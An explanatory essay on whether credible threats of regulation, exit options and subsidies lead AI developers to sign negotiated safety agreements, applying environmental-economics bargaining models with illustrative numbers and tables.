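# Do credible regulatory alternatives induce AI developers to join negotiated safety agreements?

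## What a negotiated safety agreement is, and what stands behind it

Public authorities in Europe and the United States have begun to ask AI developers to join voluntary safety agreements. Refusing has greater consequences in the EU than in the United States. In 2025 Meta said it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models that can serve many different tasks). It was the only company to refuse outright, according to thezvi's newsletter *The Week in AI Governance*. Meta must still obey the AI Act, the binding EU law behind the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer outside the code has to prove its compliance in some other way, and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. In September 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended a White House meeting where executives of six other companies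 signed an accord on advanced AI, but he did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft faces no penalty under the accord for that. Even a company that signs the one-page text and then ignores it faces no stated consequence, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

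A government that wants more companies to join a safety agreement can threaten those that refuse with a stricter rule, closer inspections or court action. Economists have studied this tactic since the 1990s, mostly in pollution control. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, reviewed their work and cited several scholars who expect voluntary measures to achieve the most when backed by a strong threat of regulation. It is less clear how far this applies to AI, partly because a developer can probably withhold a model from a country more easily than a paper company can move a mill.

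### Agreements, company policies and rules

A negotiated safety agreement is a set of safety commitments that a developer or its industry helped a public authority shape, and that the developer may accept or refuse. A signatory is a company that has formally joined the agreement.

The term "negotiated safety agreement" adapts "negotiated agreement" from environmental policy. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a report for the OECD, sorted voluntary measures by who writes the terms. Firms write unilateral commitments themselves. A public body writes a public voluntary scheme, and each firm decides whether to join. In a negotiated agreement, industry and the authority settle the terms together. An AI company's own safety policy is a unilateral commitment under this classification, since the company chose the terms and can change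 them without asking anyone.

Negotiated agreements vary a lot in how much they let industry shape. In Germany in the 1990s, industry and government bargained over the environmental target itself. In the Netherlands, the targets came out of a process that involved parliament, and industry bargained only over the means and the timetable.

A company can choose whether to join a negotiated agreement, unlike a binding rule, but some negotiated agreements are legally binding on those that join. Dutch authorities signed contracts with individual firms that a civil court could enforce, and about 90% of the Dutch agreements in one sample were legally binding. In the same sample, 97% of the German agreements were non-binding, because German constitutional law did not allow the government to sign such agreements. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment (CFIUS) negotiates conditions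 with companies when foreign investment raises a security risk. The law requires those agreements to be enforceable, according to *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article by a former CFIUS negotiator in Homeland Security News Wire. By contrast, a signatory of the EU code may withdraw from it at any time, though it cannot withdraw from the AI Act.

Negotiated rulemaking has a similar name but works differently. In this American procedure, a federal agency and the affected groups negotiate the text of a proposed rule. The agency then takes public comments as usual and may issue a final rule. That rule also binds companies that refused to take part in the talks, so the agency does not need to induce anyone to sign.

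### The default route

The default route is what a developer faces if it does not join, which may be a new law. After German industry associations promised to cut energy use per unit of output by 20%, the federal government said it would refrain from two planned measures, on waste heat and energy audits. The law may also come from a government other than the one negotiating the agreement. French car makers agreed terms with their environment ministry on scrapping old vehicles because Germany was preparing an ordinance that they expected to influence later EU rules.

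An authority can also enforce an existing law more closely against those who stay out. Many Portuguese pulp and paper mills had fallen behind existing environmental standards. The government offered signatories extra time and financial help, while other mills faced fines if inspectors found them in breach. The EU code is closer to this arrangement than to the German one because the AI Act is already law. The US government can also apply existing law to AI models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced their removal from public access. This is evidence that an administration can act without a new statute, but not that Anthropic had turned down an agreement.

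A court order is narrower because it applies to one company. A judge, or in some systems a regulator, orders the company to change a product or stop offering it, and the company negotiates while the order is in force or expected.

Denmark introduced a tax on industrial carbon dioxide emissions and offered a lower rate to energy-intensive firms that joined a scheme. Börkey and Lévêque class this as a public scheme because the state wrote it, but the incentive works the same way. In the first year, the listed heavy industrial processes paid 3 kroner per ton under the scheme, compared with 5 kroner for other heavy industry. In return, a heavy-industry firm paid for an independent energy audit and made every carbon-saving investment the audit found that would pay for itself within four years. A firm that broke its promise became liable for the full tax and had to pay back what it had saved.

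Sometimes nothing stands behind the agreement, but companies may still join for the sake of their reputation or to have a say in later law. The White House accord allows that its measures may one day enter laws or regulations, so a developer that takes this possibility seriously may see some disadvantage in staying out.

In all these cases, a developer will join only if it expects to be no worse off than if it refused, a condition economists call the participation constraint. The authority will also prefer no agreement to one that is too weak. The agreements that both sides prefer to no agreement make up the bargaining range, and a harsher default route widens it because the developer will then accept stricter terms. Instead of making refusal worse, an authority can make joining more attractive through a safe harbour, which gives legal protection to those who follow an agreed standard. The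 EU code has elements of both approaches. The European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods.

It also matters whether the default route applies only to the company that refused or to the whole industry. If a government threatens an industry with legislation, a company can free ride by staying out and hoping that its competitors do enough to keep the law away. The German agreements were open to this, and to firms joining and then doing little, because new legislation would have hit diligent and idle firms alike. The Dutch authorities wrote each firm's commitments into its operating licence and could tighten that licence alone, which left firms less to gain from waiting for others. Closer scrutiny of individual non-signatories, as in the EU, has the same effect.

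### When a threat is credible

A default route is a credible threat if the developer expects the authority to take it, because the authority has the power to do so and would rather do so than back down. The authority's power, its willingness and the developer's belief can each be missing when the other two are present.

Power is the easiest of these to check. A regulator may already hold it under a statute, or a minister may need a parliamentary majority that does not yet exist. Legal power achieves little without people who can find out what companies are doing. Randall, in *The Policy Context for Flexible, Negotiated, and Voluntary Measures*, lists the capacity for meaningful monitoring among the essential functions of government, and argues that even self-monitoring by firms depends on a credible threat of inspection.

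The authority's willingness to carry out its threat is harder to judge, because the developer has to predict what the authority would do after a refusal. By then the threat has already failed to prevent the refusal, and carrying it out would take up staff time and might lead to years of litigation or the loss of a product that voters like. The authority will go ahead only if it wants the stricter rule for its own sake or wants the next company to take it seriously. A developer that can work this out in advance will discount a threat that the authority would regret carrying out.

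Börkey and Lévêque suggest that credibility may explain why two agreements negotiated under concrete threats turned out so differently. Critics dismissed the German greenhouse gas targets as business as usual, while observers considered the targets in the Dutch chemical agreement relatively ambitious. The German government was worried about its firms' competitiveness and did not want to add to their burdens after the tax rises that followed reunification. The Dutch government had just adopted a national plan with demanding targets, and a firm that stayed out of the agreement would most likely have had to meet the same targets through ordinary regulation. The explanation is plausible, but the two countries also differed in who set the targets and in whether agreements were binding, so credibility may not account for the whole difference.

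A threat of regulation will get a developer to negotiate only if the developer believes it, and a threat that is believed will work even if it is a bluff. The French car makers, for example, acted on a forecast about EU law that could have been wrong. Researchers can rarely observe such beliefs directly. If they instead assume that a threat must have been credible because the companies signed, they can no longer test whether credible threats produce signatures.

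A law already in force removes part of the difficulty, because the duty applies without a new decision by the legislature. But the authority still has to choose to enforce it.

### Ways out

Exit is any step that lets a developer escape an authority's rules. One form is relocation, which means moving a headquarters, legal seat, staff or model training to another jurisdiction. The other is market withdrawal, which means no longer offering a product in a jurisdiction or never launching it there. Delaying a launch is a temporary form of withdrawal that costs less, so it is easier for a developer to threaten.

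Which step works depends on what brings a company under the rule in the first place.

| The rule applies to | Moving the legal seat | Moving model training | Withdrawing the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| anyone who offers a model in the territory | no escape | no escape | escape |
| companies with their seat in the territory | escape | no escape | no escape |
| model training in the territory | no escape | escape | no escape |

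The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models belong in the top row. They apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trained the model. A developer that moved from Paris to San Francisco would still have these duties as long as it sold to French customers. By contrast, a developer can escape a rule for companies incorporated in a territory by reincorporating elsewhere, and still sell to the same people.

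The table simplifies the law. One statute may use several of these tests, and some laws can apply to a company as it leaves a jurisdiction. For example, if export controls cover a model, sending it abroad may require a licence.

A developer's option to leave the market limits what any default route can achieve. A developer that would lose 100 million dollars by leaving will not accept an agreement that costs it 200 million to stay, however severe the penalties for those who remain. An authority that controls access to a large market therefore has more leverage than one that controls access to a small market. The same tests of credibility apply to the developer's threat to leave: whether it could leave, whether it would rather lose the revenue than comply, and whether the authority believes both.

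### Signing, complying and being safer

A developer that signs an agreement because of the threat of regulation may not comply with it, and even if it does, its systems may be no safer than they would have been without the agreement. Signing, compliance and added safety are therefore separate outcomes, and a high rate of one does not guarantee a high rate of the next.

Two programmes in the chemical industry had almost the same participation rate but different expected results, so counting signatories would not show which was likely to achieve more. In France, firms with 90% of the industry's turnover had signed its Responsible Care charter, a unilateral commitment that the industry adopted without any threat of legislation. The charter only recommended its codes of practice, and firms reported on themselves. Börkey and Lévêque expected it to have little effect on environmental performance,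 and early monitoring data seemed to support this. In the Netherlands, 114 of 125 chemical firms, or 91%, joined a covenant with the government and were forecast to meet the great majority of its targets for 2000.

Compliance is an imperfect measure of what an agreement achieved. Randall reports an evaluation of agreements between the Flemish government and its municipalities, in which 38% of municipalities had met all their commitments after about eight years. Many of the others had met some of theirs, and the evaluator considered the result a significant accomplishment given the low starting point. German industry could comply fully with its greenhouse gas agreement while improving more slowly than before, because the agreement required energy efficiency to improve by an average of 1.2% a year and it had improved by 1.8% a year between 1970 and 1993. Germany's agreement on phasing out CFCs,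 which damage the ozone layer, exceeded its targets, but firms might well have switched anyway because substitutes cost the same and consumers were pressing for the change.

Measuring the safety an agreement adds requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is a poor substitute. Companies that join may have been more careful to begin with, which makes the agreement look better than it is. A strong default route biases the comparison the other way. If binding law makes every company improve, the two groups will look alike, and the agreement may appear useless even though the law behind it has worked.

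A bargaining model can show which agreements the parties would accept under stated assumptions about their costs, and how ambitious those agreements would be. Randall knew of only one firm theoretical result on voluntary agreements, Segerson and Miceli's 1998 finding that they can work if there is a credible threat of regulation should self-policing fail. Whether a given government's threat is credible is an empirical question. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the threat themselves and can vary it while holding everything else constant. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) found that the severity of the threatened tax and the opportunity to communicate were critical to the results. Such experiments are good evidence of how people respond to a known threat, but much weaker evidence of how a company with lawyers, lobbyists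 and offices abroad responds to an uncertain one.

Field studies observe real companies and sometimes real emissions, so they can show whether companies complied and, with a good comparison group, whether there was an added benefit. But they often cover voluntary arrangements other than negotiated agreements. In *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*, Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton counted more than 50 federal voluntary programmes as of 2004 and noted that negotiated agreements were less common in the US. European countries had more than 300 negotiated agreements by the mid-1990s, but when Börkey and Lévêque wrote about them, many were too recent to have produced many results.

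Public records show which companies have signed the AI agreements. It is harder to establish whether they have complied, and an agreement's wording can make this impossible. The former CFIUS negotiator points out that the signatories of the White House accord "believe" that each company "should" adopt certain controls, and that a government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could show that a company had violated such terms. It is harder still to establish whether an agreement has made AI safer, because AI has no accepted measure comparable to tons of carbon dioxide.

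## Bargaining theory with one regulator and one developer

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a polluting firm that bargains with a regulator under the threat of legislation. *On Coordination of Abatement* (De Vries, 2011) calls it the seminal contribution on how strict such agreements are compared with direct regulation. This section applies the model to an AI developer, replacing tons of pollution avoided with units of safety. No such units exist, so the numbers below only illustrate the reasoning.

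### The bargain step by step

The regulator and the developer negotiate over how much safety the developer will provide. If they agree, the developer provides the agreed level and no legislation follows. If they fail to agree, a legislature imposes a mandatory rule with probability p. Segerson and Miceli treat p as a number that neither side can change.

Each side then works out what it would get on average without an agreement. The developer multiplies the cost of the rule by p and rejects any agreement that would cost it more than that, which is its participation constraint. The regulator multiplies the benefit of the rule by p and rejects any agreement worth less. In the original model, the regulator cares about social welfare, so it counts the developer's costs as well as the public's benefits. For simplicity, the regulator in the example below values only the units of safety it obtains.

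Suppose that each unit of safety costs the developer 10 under an agreement. The rule would require 6 units and cost the developer 100, rather than the 60 that 6 units would cost under an agreement, because it dictates methods and adds paperwork. If p is 0.5, refusing costs the developer 50 on average, so it will accept up to 5 units. The regulator would get 3 units on average if the talks fail, so it will reject anything less than 3. The bargaining range is therefore 3 to 5 units.

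Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier version of the paper, find that with a single firm there is always some agreement that benefits both sides. In the example, this is because the agreement provides safety more cheaply than the rule. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, show that a mutually beneficial agreement can exist even without this advantage. In their model, each further unit costs the firm more than the last, so the firm prefers providing 3 units for certain to an even chance of having to provide 6 or none. Each further unit is also worth less to the regulator than the last, so the regulator prefers the 3 certain units too. An agreement also saves the regulator the effort of getting a law passed.

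Real negotiations can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal. Spence and Gopalakrishnan discuss regulatory reforms that relied on bargaining and disappointed their supporters. They argue that participants, each holding out for a larger share, vetoed changes that would have benefited everyone.

Bargaining power determines where in the range the two sides settle. If the regulator can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will ask for 5 units. If the developer can make the offer, it will propose 3, which is what the regulator expected without a deal, so the resulting agreement adds no safety. If the two sides have equal power, bargaining theory usually applies the Nash solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of their gains. Here they would settle on 4 units.

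A higher probability of legislation raises both ends of the range. At p = 0.9, the developer would accept up to 9 units, and the regulator would reject anything below 5.4. At p = 0.1, the range is 0.6 to 1. Segerson and Miceli find in general that a more likely law leads to a stricter agreement.

### Why the agreed level can be too low

Suppose that 6 units is the efficient level, meaning that society would lose more than it gained from a seventh. At p = 0.5 no agreement can reach 6, because the developer will not go above 5. Once p reaches 0.6, the developer would accept 6 if it had to, but a developer with most of the bargaining power can still hold the regulator to little more than 3.6. Segerson and Miceli likewise find that a high enough probability of legislation makes the efficient level possible but does not guarantee it. In the model in *Voluntary Agreements in Environmental Policy*,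 by contrast, parties who can bargain over any level of emissions always settle on more pollution than is efficient, whether one side makes a final offer or they reach the Nash bargaining solution.

An agreement can fall short of the efficient level and still be better than no agreement. Four units is less than the 6 the rule would demand, but more than the 3 the regulator could expect if the rule has an even chance of passing. A critic who compares an agreement with the law a government threatened assumes that the law would have passed.

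### Whether each side keeps its promise

The model assumes that signing ends the threat. As *Legislative Threats* points out, a legislator who threatens a law also implicitly promises not to pass it if the companies comply. A developer that doubts this promise will offer less safety. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rule will be imposed anyway and cost it the full 100 on top of the agreement. Signing then has an expected cost of 20 before the developer provides any safety, so the most it will accept falls from 5 units to 3.

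The developer may also break its promise. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, studied agreements that no court can enforce, which he says includes almost all voluntary agreements. If the firm does not comply, the regulator can only go back to the legislature, and any law would come later. Firms give less weight to later costs, so the firm complies only if compliance costs less than the discounted cost of the later law.

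In the example, suppose the developer counts a cost in the next period as 80% of the same cost today. Breaking the agreement then costs it 40 on average, so it will comply with an agreement of up to 4 units and break a stricter one. But it still has a reason to sign the stricter one, because refusing costs 50 now and signing in bad faith costs 40 later. Glachant calls this a delaying strategy. A strong threat can therefore get a developer to sign almost any terms if breaking the agreement carries no separate penalty. Delay would probably be especially valuable to a developer that expects to release several generations of models before a law could take effect.

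### Threats compared with subsidies

A regulator can also pay the developer to join. In the example, a subsidy of 20 raises the most the developer will accept from 5 units to 7, because the developer subtracts the subsidy from the cost of the agreement. Without the subsidy, the regulator would have to raise the rule's cost from 100 to 140 to get the same result.

A threat costs the regulator less than a subsidy if it works, because the regulator never has to carry it out. A subsidy needs public money, and raising it through taxes imposes costs on the rest of the economy. The two approaches also imply different rights for firms. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, observes that a government that subsidises firms to pollute less in effect accepts that they have a right to pollute. Firms therefore have no reason to oppose the subsidy.

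Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches to Food Safety*, combines both incentives in one condition, which compares a food company's expected payoff from taking precautions voluntarily with its expected payoff from waiting. If the company acts voluntarily, it receives the revenue and goodwill from a safer product plus any subsidy, and pays for the precautions and any contamination that still occurs. If it waits, there is some chance that the regulator will impose the same precautions. Otherwise, it continues as before, with a higher risk of contamination.

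Without a subsidy or a threat of regulation, the company acts only if the extra sales and goodwill, plus the reduction in expected contamination losses, exceed the cost of the precautions. If refusing is certain to bring the mandatory rule, those losses no longer affect the decision, because the company will end up taking the precautions either way. It then does at least as well by acting early, even without a subsidy, because voluntary action costs no more than mandatory action and earns at least as much goodwill. This result depends on Segerson's assumption that the voluntary and mandatory precautions are equally strict, but a company that can bargain over the standard may get a weaker one.

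Segerson expects bargaining over food safety to produce more protection than bargaining over pollution, because contaminated food harms the company's own customers, who may stop buying, while pollution mostly harms other people. An AI developer would have a similar commercial reason to prevent faults that its customers notice, but less reason to prevent harm to people who never use its product.

A regulator can combine the two incentives. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson 1998) models a scheme in which the regulator shares farmers' costs of improving water quality and threatens mandatory controls or taxes if the water does not reach a set standard. In an AI agreement, a safe harbour could take the place of cost-sharing.

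### When the developer can leave

In Segerson and Miceli's model the firm stays whatever happens. The following extension lets it leave, and is an illustration rather than a published result. Let c be the cost of the agreement to the developer, D the cost of complying with the default rule, p the probability that the legislature imposes the rule, and X the cost of leaving once it has. If the legislature imposes the rule, the developer will choose the cheaper of complying and leaving. It therefore joins the agreement if

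c ≤ p × min(D, X)

where min(D, X) is the smaller of D and X.

The option to leave makes no difference if leaving costs more than complying. In the example, complying costs 100, so a developer that would lose 150 by leaving will behave like one that cannot leave. A developer that would lose only 60 will leave if the legislature imposes the rule. Refusing the agreement then costs it 30 on average, so it will accept no more than 3 units.

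The regulator's position also gets worse. If the regulator gains nothing when the developer leaves, it gets no safety after a refusal whether or not the rule passes, so it would accept even a very weak agreement. The range of agreements both sides would accept falls from 3–5 units to 0–3. With equal bargaining power, the expected agreement falls from 4 units to 1.5.

| | Range if the developer cannot leave | Range if leaving costs 60 |
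| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule costs 100, p = 0.5 | 3 to 5 | 0 to 3 |
| Rule costs 200 | 3 to 10 | 0 to 3 |
| p rises to 0.9 | 5.4 to 9 | 0 to 5.4 |
| Subsidy of 20 for joining | 3 to 7 | 0 to 5 |

Each row after the first changes one thing from the starting case, and the last row omits the subsidy's cost to the regulator. Doubling the cost of the rule has no effect on a developer that would leave anyway. Making the rule more likely still helps, and so does the subsidy, which raises the maximum the developer will accept by 2 units whether or not it can leave. A government whose developers can leave would therefore do better to make its threat more certain, or joining more attractive, than to make the threatened rule harsher.

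The regulator may even do better with a milder rule. Suppose the legislature threatens a rule that demands 3 units and costs the developer 50. The developer would rather comply than pay 60 to leave. The range is now 1.5 to 2.5 units, and with equal bargaining power the two sides settle on 2. That is more than the 1.5 they would settle on under the harsher rule, because the regulator now gets something if the talks fail.

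Two assumptions matter a lot for real cases. One is that the developer waits to see whether the rule passes before it leaves. Leaving earlier would cost it 60 for certain instead of an even chance of 60, so a threat to leave during the talks is hard to believe unless leaving will become more expensive later. The other is that withdrawal is worthless to the regulator. This is reasonable if the regulator wants the developer to make models safer for everyone. But if it only wants to keep a dangerous product away from its own residents, withdrawal may be as good as compliance. If withdrawal is worth 6 units to the regulator, the regulator will refuse anything below 3. The developer will still refuse anything above 3, so they can agree only on 3.

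### How exit weakens the threat itself

So far p has stayed at 0.5 even when the developer would leave, but this is hard to justify if the regulator decides how hard to push for the rule. In the example, the rule would drive the developer out and bring the regulator no safety. Hansen rules out any threat that would leave the government worse off if carried out. By that standard, a regulator that values the developer's presence cannot credibly threaten it with a rule that would make it leave.

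Fleckinger and Glachant offer a way to work out how far p would fall. In their model, the regulator can make legislation more likely by putting in effort, such as gathering evidence that a law is needed, and it puts in more effort when the law would bring a larger improvement. The model does not include exit, but the same reasoning applies because exit reduces what the law would achieve, and so reduces the regulator's effort.

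Suppose that the effort of getting the rule passed with probability p is as bad for the regulator as losing 6p² units of safety. The regulator will increase p until the marginal burden, 12p, equals the number of units the rule would bring. If the developer would stay, the rule brings 6 units and the regulator chooses p = 0.5, as in the original example. If the developer would certainly leave, the regulator chooses p = 0, so the developer will not accept any agreement that makes it worse off than having no rule.

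Suppose the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the developer would leave, and counts the resulting loss of jobs and tax revenue as 2 units. The rule would then bring a gain of 6 if the developer stays and a loss of 2 if it leaves. The average is a gain of 2, and p falls to about 0.17. A developer that would never leave will now accept at most 1.7 units, compared with 5 when the regulator was sure it would stay. Developers therefore have a reason to claim that they would leave even if they would not.

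In practice p may fall less than this, because the legislature may want the rule for reasons the regulator does not share, or the regulator may want to protect its reputation.

Lobbying can weaken the threat further. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) assumes that a pollution tax becomes less likely to pass as the industry's losses from it grow. If the same is true of AI rules, threatening a harsher rule may reduce what a developer will accept. Suppose doubling the cost of the rule to 200 halves p to 0.25. A developer that cannot leave will still accept up to 5 units, so the government gains nothing. A developer with an exit cost of 60 will accept at most 1.5 units, down from 3.

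A firm can also weaken the threat by voluntarily cutting some pollution before the talks begin. A law would then achieve less, so the regulator puts less effort into getting one. Fleckinger and Glachant find that such self-regulation reduces welfare if the two sides then negotiate an agreement, and increases welfare if the only alternative is legislation. In the example, a developer that provides 2 units on its own reduces the gain from the rule to 4 units, and p falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. The most safety it will accept, including those 2 units, falls from 5 to about 4.7. An AI company's own safety policy could have this effect, even if the policy is sincere.

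### Agreements that leave society worse off

An agreement that benefits both parties may still harm others. In Hansen's model, the government negotiates with an industry association, and the legislature, which would otherwise have written the law, takes no part. The government may care more or less than the legislature about pollution and tax revenue. Both the government and the industry must do better under the agreement than under the law, but the bargain does not protect the people whose interests the legislature would have given more weight.

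For example, suppose a law would cost an industry 40 in pollution control and 60 in pollution taxes. The industry offers to achieve the same reduction through its own less efficient scheme, at a cost of 80, in exchange for paying no tax. The industry saves 20. A government that does not care much about the tax revenue will accept. But the tax would only have been a transfer from firms to the public, so society spends 80 on a reduction it could have had for 40.

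Giving the legislature a veto makes such agreements less common, Hansen finds, but does not eliminate them.

Other models are more favourable to agreements. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, environmental and industry groups compete to influence the legislature, and the two sides always reach an agreement that improves welfare and is more efficient than the pollution limit the legislature would have set. *The Impact of Voluntary Environmental Agreements on Firms' Incentives for Technology Adoption* (Lehmann, 2000) models an industry that can fight planned regulation politically if its talks with the regulator fail, and finds that agreements leave welfare unchanged.

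These results differ partly because the models make different assumptions about who negotiates. Fleckinger and Glachant say that agreements improve welfare in their model because the regulator is benevolent. Such a regulator will not sign an agreement that is worse for society than the expected result of legislation. Hansen's government might sign one, because it has its own priorities. For instance, a government that wants to attract AI companies could accept a weak agreement that a more cautious legislature would reject.

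Enforcement matters too, even if the regulator is benevolent. When Glachant assumed that firms always comply, agreements were more efficient than the law. A firm would accept stricter terms than the law would impose because it saved the cost of lobbying. When he dropped that assumption, agreements were more efficient only in some cases. If lobbying has little influence on the legislature, the law would be strict, which makes it both a good alternative to the agreement and a severe punishment for breaking it. That punishment leads a patient firm to comply, so the agreement does better. An impatient firm would break the agreement, so the government should legislate. When lobbying has a lot of influence, the result is reversed. He concludes that governments should use voluntary agreements very selectively.

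### Whether the threat has to be strong

According to *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007), the main conclusion of single-firm models is that voluntary approaches are most likely to meet their targets under a strong threat of costly regulation. Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell have challenged this with evidence that companies join programmes when there is no serious threat, and with a model in which a stronger threat reduces voluntary action.

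The evidence comes from American climate policy in the 1990s. The Clinton administration proposed an energy tax in 1993 and withdrew it after business groups organised against it. Later that year it published a climate plan that relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon and Maxwell interviewed officials at the Environmental Protection Agency, and none said that threats had been important in creating its voluntary programmes. The agency typically used these programmes where it had no legal authority to regulate. Johnson & Johnson joined several of them and received free software, technical advice and case studies on saving energy, which Lyon and Maxwell regard as small subsidies.

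This shows that companies will sign without a threat, but the programmes required little of them. Many of the measures also saved the companies money, so the cost of joining in the condition above was close to zero or even negative, and companies could gain from joining even when p was zero. The climate plan missed its goal of returning US greenhouse gas emissions to their 1990 level by 2000. This case therefore doesn't show that a government can get developers to accept expensive terms without a threat.

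*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) models an industry that decides how much to cut pollution before an environmental group decides whether to campaign for a law. The industry's cost is the square of the amount it cuts. The law would require a cut of 0.5, and the group has to pay a fixed cost to campaign. If the industry has already cut enough, a campaign is not worth that cost, so the group does not run one.

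As the law becomes more likely to pass, the industry has to do more to keep the group from campaigning. Eventually it may prefer to do nothing and accept the risk that the law passes. The table uses the model's equations with a campaign cost of 0.05.

| Chance that the law passes after a campaign | Cut needed to prevent the campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
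| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | cut 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.050 | do nothing |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.191 | 0.200 | cut 0.44 |

When the chance that the law passes rises from 15% to 20%, voluntary action stops completely. The law would make up for only part of that loss, since a 20% chance of a 0.5 cut is an expected cut of 0.1. The industry acts voluntarily again when the chance reaches 80%, because it is then very likely to face the law if it waits.

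This result applies to companies that act on their own, but not to a negotiated agreement in the same setting. The industry cannot reverse its cut, so the group keeps the benefit even if it then campaigns for more. Only a large cut would therefore stop it from campaigning. If the group could instead promise not to campaign in return for a cut, and the industry would otherwise do nothing, the group would accept a much smaller one. With a 20% chance that the law passes, it would accept a cut of 0.05, which would cost the industry 0.0025, compared with 0.05 for waiting. Under the same equations, a deal is possible at every probability at which the group would otherwise campaign, and the smallest cut the group would accept rises as the law becomes more likely.

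## Bargaining theory with several competing developers

The one-firm model leaves out the developer's competitors, and with them the temptation to free ride when a government threatens a whole industry.

### Why some firms join and others stay out

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, ask whether this temptation ruins the agreement. In their model, a regulator caps an industry's total emissions and taxes every firm if the total exceeds the cap. Firms that join share the necessary cuts equally, and the others pollute as before.

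Their simplest example has two identical firms. Each emits 10 units and earns 100, and cutting emissions costs a firm the square of the number of units it cuts. The regulator wants total emissions to fall from 20 units to 16, and threatens a tax of 4 per unit. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units at a cost of 4 and pay 32 on the 8 units it still emitted, leaving it with 64. The table shows one firm's earnings.

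| | The other firm joins | The other firm stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm joins | 96 | 84 |
| This firm stays out | 100 | 64 |

Each firm does better by staying out if the other joins, and by joining if the other stays out, even though it must then make all 4 units of cuts alone. So one firm joins and the other free rides. They meet the target, but the cuts cost 16 in total, compared with 8 if the firms had shared them. The model doesn't predict which firm will join. Dawson and Segerson show that even when one firm can cut pollution more cheaply, the other may end up making all the cuts.

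In a larger industry, the firms that join form the smallest group whose members do at least as well by joining as by paying the tax. With five such firms and a target of 40 units, down from 50, two firms join. Each cuts 5 units and earns 75. Each has a reason to stay, because if one left, the other would have to cut all 10 units and earn nothing, so it would leave too and every firm would face the tax. A third firm has no reason to join because the industry already meets its target.

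Dawson and Segerson prove that a group like this always exists in their model, but it may never form. In the five-firm example, no firm would join alone, because it would earn nothing instead of the 64 it would keep under the tax. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to form the group anyway, because an agreement leaves none of them worse off. That seems optimistic, since each firm would rather be one of the three that stay out and may wait for others to join.

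A stricter target can reduce free riding. If the two firms had to halve their emissions to 10 units, a firm acting alone would have to stop polluting and would earn nothing, compared with 25 under the tax. Neither firm could then count on the other to meet the target alone, so an agreement that both join would be stable. Full participation is also more likely in an industry with few firms, and only a few developers build the most advanced AI.

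But the model assumes that one firm can make up for another by cutting its own emissions more. This works for total emissions but probably not for many AI risks, because extra testing by one developer does not make another developer's model safer. If the target is that every advanced model passes a certain test, the industry can meet it only if every developer takes part. Free riding is then impossible, but a single refusal is enough to trigger the rule for everyone.

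### Threatening only the firms that refuse

A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by taxing only the firms that stay out. Dawson and Segerson mention such schemes but do not model them. In their two-firm example, a firm that refused would earn 64 whatever the other firm did, while a firm that joined and cut 2 units would earn 96, so both would join. Each would accept a cut of up to 6 units, at which it would still earn 64. Every firm would face the participation constraint from the one-firm model and would have no reason to wait for its competitors. Denmark took this approach when it charged a lower carbon tax to firms that joined its energy scheme.

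A threat against only the firms that refuse is also easier to believe. If a firm refused, an authority that had threatened the whole industry would have to punish the companies that cooperated too, and it might hesitate. The disadvantage of threatening firms individually is that the authority must monitor each one, whereas a threat against the industry requires it to measure only total emissions. This matters less for advanced AI, where there are few developers to monitor and no total to measure.

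### Removing the reward for delay

Sometimes a regulator cannot tell who caused the harm. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, study farms whose runoff pollutes the same lake. The regulator gives the farmers one period to meet a pollution target voluntarily. If they succeed, it imposes no tax but keeps the threat of one for the next period. If they fail, it pays for a study of each farm and then imposes a permanent tax. Each farmer's tax depends on how far pollution in the whole lake exceeds a cutoff, which may be the target or a lower level.

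The choice of cutoff and starting date changes what the farmers do. Suppose two identical farmers must cut pollution by a total of 4 units, and each farmer's cost is the square of the number of units they cut. The total cost is lowest when each cuts 2 units. The tax is 4 per unit for each farmer, and the interest rate is 10% a year. The paper's equations give the following results.

| When the tax starts | Cutoff | What happens in the first year |
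| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first year | The target | Both farmers do nothing |
| After the first year | 1 unit below the target | Both do nothing, or they meet the target with one farmer cutting up to 2.7 units and the other as little as 1.3 |
| In the first year | The target | Each farmer cuts 2 units |

If the tax starts later and the cutoff equals the target, the farmers can ignore the target for a year and then meet it without paying any tax. Lowering the cutoff removes this advantage because they would then pay tax every year, even while meeting the target. But a farmer who wants to avoid those payments will do more than their share, which lets a neighbour do less.

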